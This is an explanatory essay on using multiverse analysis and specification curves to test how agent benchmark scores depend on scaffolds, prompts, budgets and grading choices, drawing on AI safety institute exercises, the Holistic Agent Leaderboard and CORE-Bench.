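# Multiverse Analysis for Claims about What Frontier AI Agents Can Do

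## Why one agent gets many scores, and where multiverse analysis comes from

Multiverse analysis is a way to find out how much a research result depends on choices the researcher could reasonably have made differently. The researcher repeats the study under every defensible combination of those choices, or a sample of them, and reports all the results. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method in the 2010s, mostly for experiments and surveys on people. It also suits tests of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), because an agent's score depends on both the model and how the evaluator set up the test.

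The same problem turns up in much simpler tests. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate AI models, each tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean. The margins of error on the American and British scores were only about half a percentage point, but they cover chance within one team's set-up, not differences between set-ups.

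The teams then swapped code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs for extracting the final answer from the model's text worked differently, and they had set different limits on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model could use. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

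Debugging could not reconcile the scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, because the same teams had deliberately written different prompts. The British team used basic instructions and no examples, and Llama got an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7. No team had made a mistake, and each score is a fair measure of how well Llama does on SQuAD2.0. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that a distribution of scores across set-ups gave a fuller picture of the model. This is the idea behind multiverse analysis, though the Network did not use that name.

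### One task, from prompt to score

On GSM8K, the model reads a question and writes an answer. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can use tools to take actions and see the results. The software that runs this loop is the scaffold, often called a "harness". It supplies the prompts and tools, controls how much of the history the model can see, and determines when the loop stops.

The Network's second joint exercise covered testing across languages, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third turned to agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Part of the third exercise used Intercode, a benchmark of 79 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Task 79 illustrates what happens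 between a prompt and a score.

The prompt gave the format of a flag, specified that the agent would have to break RSA encryption three times, and named two files, public-key.txt and encrypt.txt. The agent used its command-line tool to print both files but got an error, because the prompt had the wrong name for the second file, which was actually encrypt.py. In the attempt that Seah and colleagues reproduce, the agent then tried to factor the large numbers directly, the computations timed out, and the agent gave up. It could also have stopped by submitting a flag or reaching its limit of 2.5 million tokens. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent finds the right flag, so this one failed. Each model made ten attempts at each task, 790 in all, and its benchmark score is the share of attempts that succeeded. Seah and colleagues blame the wrong file name for four failures in the ten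 attempts at Task 79.

Someone chose the prompt, the tools, the token limit, whether the agent could give up, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. A complete set of such choices, from the scaffold to the statistics, is called a specification, and it yields one result.

### What the agentic exercise found about method

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the exercise was about testing methods rather than ranking models, and it identifies the models only by letter. In the cybersecurity part, Seah and colleagues ran Models E and F on Intercode and on a harder benchmark, Cybench, under a baseline set-up. They then changed one setting at a time and were surprised that most changes made no clear difference. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing a single tool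 had a significant effect on success.

That is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. The confidence intervals were wide, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The agents also easily worked around the missing tools. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line, since it was still installed on the machine. Changing one setting at a time also reveals little about how settings act in combination. A prompt that makes no difference when an agent has all its tools might matter a good deal when some are missing.

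Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, mattered for only one model. Seah and colleagues report in both their statistical analysis and their detailed discussion of temperature that Model E got worse as temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. (Their closing list of findings swaps the two models, presumably by mistake.) They suspect that a setting outside the comparison explains the difference. Model F ran with extra limits that keep the model from picking very unlikely words, and Model E ran without them.

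The other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, tested a scoring choice. Human annotators and two judge models labelled the same transcripts as safe or unsafe. Depending on the language of the task, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges tended to be more lenient than the humans, so these disagreements mostly did not cancel out in the average.

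Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to try out settings on a few tasks first and to optimise them for each model. This is a sensible way to find out the best a model can do, but the evaluator must then also decide how long to keep trying. Psychologists had already learned how much harm that kind of freedom can do.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave this freedom its usual name, "researcher degrees of freedom". These are the choices in a study that could reasonably have gone another way: when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine, and what to control for. To show how such choices can produce a false result, they had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a neutral instrumental. After adjusting for the age of the students' fathers,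 they found that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, with p = .040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers by custom call a result significant when p is below .05.) The conclusion is impossible, even though the data were real and the test was legitimate.

They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed. With one fixed analysis, about 5% should be significant. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% when researchers added ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% when they could choose whether to include gender in the analysis, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four freedoms would find a significant effect 60.7% of the time.

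Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith can have the same problem as one who tries many and publishes what works. Let y be the data, φ the full set of analysis choices and T the resulting test. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing any data, the test is T(y; φ) and its error rate is what it should be. If the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, the problem is obvious. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead look at the data, choose the analysis that seems right for those data, and run only that one. The choice then depends on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)).

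A p-value describes what would happen if a study were repeated many times and there were no real effect. Each repetition would produce different data, and the same honest researcher would make different, equally sensible choices about how to analyse it. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. A difference found only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, because women may respond more to context. The researcher tests only the pattern that appears in the data, but each test they would have run on different data was another chance to mistake noise for an effect.

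Agent evaluators take forking paths when they open the logs because a score looks odd. If they debug only surprising results, they will miss bugs that produce the scores they expected. The three institutes looked for errors in their GSM8K runs because their results disagreed. If Singapore had tested alone and expected a score of about 89.9%, it would have had little reason to check how its program read the answers.

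### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Simmons and colleagues had asked reviewers to make authors show that their results do not depend on arbitrary decisions. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, turned that demand into a procedure in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step of data processing, combine them, discard inconsistent combinations, and run the same analysis on every resulting dataset.

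Steegen et al. tried multiverse analysis on a study that Gelman and Loken had also criticised, in which Kristina Durante and colleagues linked women's fertility over the menstrual cycle to their religious and political attitudes. In the first experiment, with 275 women, higher fertility appeared to be associated with less religiosity among single women and more among women in relationships (p = .012). Steegen et al. found five data-processing decisions that could have been made differently. There were five ways to define high and low fertility, two to estimate the start of the next period, three to decide who counts as single, three to exclude irregular cycles and two to exclude women unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante's group. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The effect was significant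 in 7 of the remaining 120.

The second experiment, with 502 women, had originally given p = .004. In the multiverse analysis, 88 of its 210 specifications were significant. A grid of all the p-values showed that much of the disagreement came from one answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. When Steegen et al. counted these women as being in relationships, the effect mostly disappeared. A better-worded question would have removed the need to choose. Pre-registration, which means publishing the analysis plan before the data come in, would still have required a choice. It stops researchers from choosing in light of the results, but readers still see only one of the 210 specifications.

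It's hard to interpret 88 out of 210. All the specifications use data from the same women, so their results are correlated, and a fluke that makes one significant will tend to make many significant. Steegen et al. do not offer a test for this. They tentatively suggest averaging the p-values, and otherwise leave readers to argue about which options are better.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) add the statistical test that multiverse analysis lacks. They plot the estimates from all reasonable specifications in order of size, with a panel underneath that marks the choices behind each one. They then compare the whole curve with the curves that would arise if there were no effect. When they applied this to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, 37 of 1,728 specifications gave a significant result. They then shuffled the names among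 the storms 500 times, and 425 of the shuffled datasets gave at least 37 significant results (p = .85), so the real data look like data with no effect. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry by the open-science group FORRT, also distinguishes the two methods by how they display the results and whether they add inferential statistics. The methods are easy to combine, and Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers pre-register the entire curve.

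### Run choices and analysis choices

Both demonstrations used existing data. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, points out that researchers also make arbitrary choices when they collect data, as well as when they process and analyze it. Researchers can't repeat past hurricanes with different names, but an evaluator can rerun an agent with a different prompt. Multiverse analysis of agents can therefore include data collection choices, which the original methods mostly did not vary.

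A run choice, such as the prompt, the tools or the temperature, changes what the agent does, so trying another option takes new runs. An analysis choice changes only how the evaluator scores or summarises stored runs. Examples are the rule for reading an answer and whether the judge is a human or a model. The GSM8K discrepancy involved a run choice, the token limit, and an analysis choice, the answer parser.

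Some run choices can become analysis choices if the logs are detailed enough. Seah and colleagues ran their agents with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, then simulated lower limits by counting a success only if the agent had reached it within the smaller budget. This works as long as the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that can see its remaining budget may work differently under a lower limit, in which case testing that limit requires a new run.

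Analysis choices cost almost nothing to vary, and they can matter as much as the expensive kind. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment, such as an unavailable service, in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues ask whether to exclude tasks on which this keeps happening. In one set of baseline runs, Model E scored 67.5% on Intercode and Model F scored 56.5%. Removing failures from those runs at the same 13% and 40% rates would raise the scores to roughly 70% and 68%. This estimate is crude because it mixes runs at different temperatures and removes failures while keeping any successes that hit the same faults. Still, most of Model E's 11 pp lead depends on how the evaluator treats broken environments.

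New runs also add noise. In a multiverse on a fixed dataset, any difference between two specifications' results comes from the choices, but two sets of agent runs can differ even when every choice is the same. This noise is large. At identical settings, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. New runs take time, too. Simonsohn and colleagues could estimate 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets, or 864,000 in all, from a single table of storms, while Seah and colleagues had time for two alternative prompts and two reduced sets of tools.

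## First step: state what the claim is about

An evaluator who can't afford to run every specification has to choose which ones to run based on what the score is meant to show. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, says they should begin by establishing why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision. The guide comes from the network of safety institutes behind the GSM8K tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It mainly covers tests without agents, but this advice matters even more for agents, which have more settings to choose.

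### Five meanings of "model A scores 60%"

Let s(m, c) be model m's long-run average score under specification c, so that run-to-run noise averages out. Let C be the set of N defensible specifications. "Model A scores 60%" can then mean at least five different claims.

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 60% in one fixed set-up, c₀ | s(A, c₀) = 60% | Repeat runs of c₀ that settle at a different score |
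| A scores 60% on average over set-ups | (1/N) Σ s(A, c) = 60%, summing over C | A larger or fairer sample of C with a different mean |
| A scores at least 60% in every set-up | min s(A, c) ≥ 60% over C | One specification clearly below 60% |
| The best score A reaches in any set-up is 60% | max s(A, c) = 60% over C | One specification clearly above 60% |
| The product built on A scores 60% | s(A, c(A)) = 60%, where c(A) includes the product's own scaffold | Repeat runs of the same product version that settle at a different score |

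A bad result with an unusual prompt doesn't affect a claim about one fixed set-up and lowers an average only slightly, but it is enough to refute a claim about every set-up. A later section covers how to test such a claim when the scores are noisy. An average also depends on what the evaluator puts into C. Someone who adds ten near-copies of a good prompt will raise the average without learning anything new about the model.

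The claim about the best score has two parts that need different evidence. An evaluator needs only one specification that reaches 60% to show that A can do so, but showing that A can't do better would require ruling out every scaffold that nobody has built yet. Failed attempts to beat 60% make that limit more believable but never prove it. Safety decisions often depend on whether the limit is real. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a line from the draft guidance in which NIST accepts that high-stakes risk assessments may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour.

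*State of What Art?* (2024) defines both a maximum and an average score over a set of paraphrased instructions. It recommends the maximum for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into an application, and the average for a company presenting a new model. The two scores can be very different. On one rhyming task, two small models of the time, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, both reached 0.74 with their best wording but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all wordings. The highest of many noisy scores is also partly luck, so the paper advises developers to check the best prompt on new examples.

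### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and CORE-Bench

Researchers at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) largely because nobody could compare models fairly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of nine agent benchmarks, earlier evaluators had run only two with the same scaffold on four or more of the models the researchers were interested in. The researchers therefore set up standard scaffolds that could take any model, and ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000.

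The design assumed that models and scaffolds are loosely coupled, which can be written as s(m, c) ≈ a(m) + b(c), where a(m) is the model's contribution and b(c) is the scaffold's. If so, b(c) cancels out when models A and B share a scaffold. The gap between them is then about a(A) − a(B) under any scaffold, so testing with one is enough. HAL's own results suggested that this assumption might not hold. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

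In late November 2025 the HAL team published a score for Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on CORE-Bench Hard. In each of the benchmark's 45 tasks, the agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce the paper's results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and it scored 78%. The HAL team checked this result and published it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

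The older Claude Opus 4.1 went the other way. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the exact scores, each from a single run:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 42.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.1 scores higher under CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scores higher under Claude Code, and it also has the higher average and maximum over the two scaffolds. Their minimums are equal. The claim that Opus 4.5 "scores 60%" is true of its average over these two scaffolds, but its score with each one was far from 60%. Opus 4.5's lead under Claude Code is 16 tasks out of 45. It deserves more trust than Opus 4.1's lead under CORE-Agent, which is only four tasks and could easily be noise in single runs.

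The team offered two possible explanations for the jump and did not choose between them. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The other scores don't settle which is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% with CORE-Agent to 62% with Claude Code, which fits both explanations, but the older Sonnet 4 also rose, from 33% to 47%. Running Opus 4.5 in a plain third-party scaffold would help, because a high score would point to a problem with CORE-Agent rather than a special fit with Claude Code.

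Scoring also affected the results. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range estimated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader marked tiny rounding differences as errors. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected or misjudged, and dropped one task that had become impossible. After these corrections, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95%. The leaderboard shows a corrected score for that pair only, so the 95% differs from Opus 4.1's 51% in model, scaffold and scoring rules.

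The HAL team wrote that loose coupling between models and scaffolds might no longer be a safe assumption, and began to consider scaffolds suited to particular models. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard and is working on measures of reliability, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website.

### What belongs to the thing being compared

Whether Claude Code's help should count in Opus 4.5's favour depends on what the evaluator is comparing. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to decide two things before comparing scores. The first is the "candidate boundary", which separates what is being compared from its surroundings. The second is the "condition policy", which specifies whether everything outside the boundary stays fixed or varies over a list of conditions announced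 in advance. Any other difference between the candidates is a confound.

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If they shared a scaffold, the four-point gap is evidence about the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in an agent that its own developers had optimised, the gap is evidence about two complete systems, and the higher-scoring system may well contain the weaker model. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where an engine on a test bench and a car on a track both give valid measurements, but nobody can credit a faster lap to the engine alone.

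The boundary also determines which choices a multiverse analysis may vary. If the candidate is a model, the prompt lies outside the boundary, and rewording it tests whether the model's score is robust. Rewording the built-in prompt of a product creates a different product, but the evaluator can still vary things outside the product, such as the budget or the state of the websites it visits. For scoring, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same criteria and graders for all models whatever the goal, and letting only the prompts and settings depend on it.

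Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on the difference that the boundary makes. They reanalysed HAL's data by splitting the variation in results into parts. V(model) is how much models differ after averaging over scaffolds, V(scaffold) is how much scaffolds differ after averaging over models, and V(fit) is how much particular models suit particular scaffolds. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects what the evaluator wants to rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. With k scaffolds, and "task noise" for the terms that shrink as the evaluator adds tasks, the formulas are roughly:

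- for ranking complete systems, [V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(fit)] / [V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(fit) + task noise]
- for ranking models, V(model) / [V(model) + V(fit)/k + task noise]

V(fit) counts as signal in the formula for systems and as error in the formula for models. V(scaffold) drops out of the formula for models because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935–0.994 for systems and 0.148–0.841 for models. Adding tasks doesn't change V(fit)/k, so on Online Mind2Web, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

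Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds agree on the order of the models. Agreement on CORE-Bench Hard was surprisingly high at 0.852, the highest of the nine benchmarks, though the 95% interval is wide (0.631 to 0.947). This is compatible with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 changing places. Scores on the leaderboard run from about 4% to 78%, and a change of scaffold will rarely lift the weakest models above the strongest. High agreement across such a wide range is therefore little help to someone choosing between two models near the top.

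### A shared scaffold or each model's own

The main argument for a shared scaffold is that it makes differences between models easier to attribute. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs every model through identical code, with no prompts or retry rules written for a particular model. It does not test inside products such as Claude Code because a product's score reflects its maker's engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce the score after the product is updated. A product is also a poor shared scaffold. Zhu and colleagues point out that testing a model in a product designed around a different model may measure compatibility more than ability.

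A shared scaffold limits the evaluator's freedom, too. The research organisation Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", in which the evaluator repeatedly adjusts the scaffold to raise the model's score on the benchmark used to test it. If the evaluator spends a week on adjustments for one model and an afternoon on them for another, the comparison partly measures the evaluator's effort.

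The opposing argument is that no shared scaffold is neutral. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that developers may have trained a model to use tools in a particular way, so the same scaffold can suit one model better than another even before either starts reasoning about the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give the example of a scaffold that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They accept comparisons under a single scaffold only as rankings under that scaffold. Zhu and colleagues, who defend shared scaffolds for comparing models, also concede that these may favour some model families.

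*Claw-Eval* checked for such a bias towards Claude. Its scaffold rejected only 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models, and three models from other families had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that the tool format does not favour Claude, but it doesn't show whether the scaffold's instructions or its way of managing the agent's work hold some models back, as CORE-Agent may have done with Opus 4.5. A shared scaffold can also become outdated as models improve, and then it will underestimate the newest ones most. Results from CORE-Agent also matter little to people who use Opus 4.5 through Claude Code.

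To compare models, Epoch AI usually considers a standardised scaffold sufficient, and it suggests mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding tasks. To find out what frontier AI can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. The first design compares s(A, c₀) with s(B, c₀), and the second compares s(A, c(A)) with s(B, c(B)) if each model has its own product. Both are reasonable, but neither covers all five claims. Testing one minimal scaffold doesn't show the average or minimum score over scaffolds. A product's score is only a lower bound on the maximum, and is sometimes well below it. For example, Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, its own maker's product, than in CORE-Agent.

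An evaluator with enough money can do both. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tests every combination of four scaffolds and three or four models on each of its benchmarks, and runs every task four times. Tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions are the same throughout, but each scaffold keeps its own prompts and context management. Outside this grid, the paper includes two models paired with their makers' scaffolds as references: GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek Harness. The grid supports claims about averages, minimums and maximums over the four scaffolds, and the two pairings support claims about products. This is expensive, since the summary across benchmarks alone required 35,472 attempts.

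Even a small study can make clear which claim it is making. Zhu and colleagues suggest naming the reference configuration when reporting that one model outperforms another, and giving the lowest and highest scores when conditions vary. For the CORE-Bench episode, that would mean writing that Opus 4.5 scored from 42% to 78% across CORE-Agent and Claude Code under the original grading, with one run of each.

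## Second step: list the choices and keep the defensible ones

Once evaluators know what they are claiming, they can list the choices they could reasonably have made differently, then decide which options belong in the multiverse. This table is a working list of choices for agent benchmarks, with two realistic options for each.

| Kind | Choice | Two realistic options | New runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
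| Run | Scaffold | CORE-Agent, or Claude Code | Yes |
| Run | System prompt | Task instructions only, or instructions plus a worked example | Yes |
| Run | Tools | Command line only, or command line and browser | Yes |
| Run | Step and token budget | 20 steps, or 100 | Yes, unless logs from the larger budget can stand in for the smaller |
| Run | Reasoning setting | Medium effort, or high | Yes |
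| Run | Context handling | Drop the oldest messages, or summarise them | Yes |
| Run | Number of attempts | One per task, or ten | Only to add attempts |
| Run | Machine resources | 8 GB of memory, or 32 GB | Yes |
| Analysis | Answer extraction | Require an exact format, or accept any clear answer | No |
| Analysis | Judge model | A model from the same developer as the agent's, or from another | No, but the new judge must read the stored transcripts |
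| Analysis | Crashed or unparseable runs | Count as failures, or exclude | No |
| Analysis | Task subset | All tasks, or only those without known faults | No |
| Analysis | pass@1 or pass@k | Chance that one attempt succeeds, or that at least one of five does | No, if there are at least k attempts per task |
| Analysis | Averaging | Equal weight for each task, or for each category of task | No |
| Analysis | Statistical model | Treat tasks as independent, or allow for similar tasks in groups | No |

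With two options for each of the 15 choices, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 specifications. If an evaluator makes ten attempts per task from the start, only seven of the choices require new runs. Covering every specification would then take 2⁷ = 128 sets of runs, still far too many for most budgets.

Some choices are easy to miss because people forget they made them. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the candidate boundary, point out that a provider's content filter can reject a request before the model answers, and a benchmark that checks only final answers will record this as a failure. Anyone who runs an open model must choose an inference engine, the software that computes the model's output. Different engines can produce different text from the same weights and input, and a small difference early in a run can change everything the agent does afterwards. The scaffold also needs rules for recognising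 tool calls and retrying malformed ones.

Evaluators can vary the analysis choices without rerunning the agents only if they keep good records. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation framework that stores each run's tool calls, logs and final environment state, so evaluators can add a new measure, such as safety, after the runs are finished.

### Equivalent, nonequivalent and uncertain options

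The inventors of multiverse analysis and specification curves wanted researchers to include only reasonable options, but gave little guidance on how to recognise one. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, propose asking, before looking at the results, whether the options should give practically the same answer. They distinguish three types of decision:

- Type E (equivalent): there is good reason to expect the same answer from each option, so the choice really is arbitrary. These options belong together in one multiverse.
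- Type N (nonequivalent): there is good reason to think that one option is better, or that the options answer different questions. The researcher should drop the worse option or analyse it separately.
- Type U (uncertain): nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or they probably differ but nobody can tell which is better. The researcher should examine them separately and call the analysis exploratory.

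Options can fail to be equivalent for three reasons, all of which occur in agent benchmarks. One option may measure the same thing less accurately, as when an answer parser misses correct answers. One may give a less precise estimate, as when an agent is scored on 10 tasks instead of 79. Or the options may estimate different things, as pass@1 and pass@5 do. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. That gap follows from the definitions and doesn't show whether the agent's performance is robust.

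Both measures are still defensible. Short et al. call an analysis defensible if it could pass peer review as the only one in a paper, and treat equivalence as a separate question for later. They also advise judging whole combinations of choices. For example, high reasoning effort and a small token budget may each be fine alone, but together they can leave the model with no tokens to act. Short et al. want researchers to list the combinations they rejected and explain why, so that readers can judge how the exclusions affected the result.

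The typology needs some adapting for agents. A psychologist usually wants to estimate one effect, and the specifications are different ways of estimating it. An agent has no score without a set-up, so whether two set-ups are equivalent depends on the claim. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* that the choice of options depends on the researcher's purpose. Researchers testing whether an effect is robust should keep their options as equivalent as possible, while those looking for where it disappears may deliberately include nonequivalent ones.

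### Three agent cases

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on coding tasks and finds two scaffolds that developers still maintain and that support both models. Both scaffolds are defensible, but they are Type U, not Type E, unless there is evidence that they give similar results for these models. This evidence is needed because a change of scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Without it, the evaluator should run both scaffolds and show the results separately. If the claim is explicitly about the average or minimum over maintained scaffolds, the evaluator can pool the results, because the difference between scaffolds is then part of what the claim describes.

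A scaffold that cuts off the model's answers is almost always Type N. A cut-off answer fails even if the model had solved the task, so the score partly measures how briefly the model writes. The evaluator can check the logs for cut-offs and set a limit in advance, for example by excluding any scaffold that cuts off more than 1% of final answers. The decision to exclude a scaffold should depend on its cut-offs, not its scores. Similarly, in a worked example, Del Giudice and Gangestad judge a doubtful biomarker by how well it agrees with the other biomarkers, without looking at its relation to the outcome they are studying.

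If a product on sale cuts off answers, though, the fault belongs in its score. Dropping old messages from a long history, unlike cutting off answers, is Type U, because every scaffold has to do something when the history no longer fits, and an evaluator usually can't know in advance which method suits a given model.

Some tasks need the web, such as finding a recent figure on a government site. The agent can look the figure up if it has a browser, but otherwise it can only guess or remember. These options test different abilities, so they are Type N, and averaging their results isn't useful. An evaluator who wants to know how well the agent finds information should leave out the version without a browser. Comparing the two could still be interesting as a separate study of what the browser adds.

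Adding the browser also creates a choice between the live web and a fixed collection of pages. Zhu and colleagues contrast BrowseComp, a benchmark without a fixed collection, with BrowseComp-Plus, which has one. The live web is closer to real use, but it changes between runs. A fixed collection gives every model the same evidence, though it may lack pages that a good searcher would have found. For a claim about how well agents do research in practice, this choice is Type U.

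### Padding, and what to do about it

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that poor specifications can far outnumber good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad show how quickly this happens. Five choices with two options each make 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one specification, or 3% of the multiverse, uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%.

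One simulation generated data on 300 people in whom inflammation increases depression, with a true effect of 0.20 in standardised units. The first analysis combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 ways to treat outliers, making 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the effects were significant. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation makes no difference to depression.

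Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify, which left two multiverses of six specifications each, one that controlled for fatigue and one that didn't. Leaving fatigue out was correct for these data, and all six effects were then significant, between 0.14 and 0.16. (They fell short of 0.20 because the biomarkers measure inflammation imperfectly.) With fatigue included, the effects fell between −0.04 and 0.01. The simulation is convincing about the danger of padding, but less convincing that keeping only justifiable options solves the problem. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which multiverse was right because they had simulated the data. A real researcher couldn't tell from the data alone, and would be left with one multiverse that shows an effect and one that doesn't.

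Padding can also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks in two sound set-ups, and the evaluator adds 30 set-ups in which a broken tool makes success impossible. The average falls to 3.75%. A claim about the best score is unaffected because the maximum is still 60%, but it is no longer true that the model reaches 60% in every set-up.

Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers should justify in writing, with evidence or theory, why they treat options as equivalent or not. Readers can challenge a stated reason much more easily than an unexplained list. But Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, expect Type U decisions to be common, and warn that every researcher may end up with a different multiverse. They give the example of Orben and Przybylski, who ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets about teenagers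 and digital technology and found only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media.

Agent evaluators can justify leaving out broken specifications more easily than researchers studying teenage unhappiness, who have no record of its true causes. Evaluators have logs, which can show that a web service was down or an answer was cut off. Evaluators have a harder time justifying a choice between two working scaffolds, because evidence from last year's models may not apply to this year's.

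Another reply is to ask outside experts. Heyman and colleagues describe a four-step procedure. The researchers first state the question and the purpose of the multiverse. They then collect possible analyses from published papers or a survey of experts, and combine them into a provisional multiverse. Finally, in a second survey, experts mark each option as appropriate or not, rank the appropriate ones, and correct the order of the analysis steps. The experts can do this without seeing the data, which keeps them from favouring options that give a result they like.

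Surveying experts makes it harder for one team to include a weak option or omit an awkward one. It would work well for agent benchmarks, since evaluators could do the survey before paying for any runs. The main difficulty is choosing the experts. Heyman and colleagues note that a wide invitation may bring in poorer suggestions, while a handful of close colleagues may be unrepresentative. Many of the people who know a scaffold best also helped to build it, or work for a company whose model is being tested. Even independent experts can agree on an option only because it is customary.

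The remaining approach is to display the results separately, with a panel or summary for each contested option. Readers can then see which disagreement matters, as they can with fatigue in the simulation. Separate display also guards against the impression that a result is more likely to be true because more specifications produce it. Rohrer and colleagues, citing earlier work on multiverse visualisations, call this the "illusion of probability". However, each contested choice with two options doubles the number of panels. Three such choices need eight panels, and few readers will study them all.

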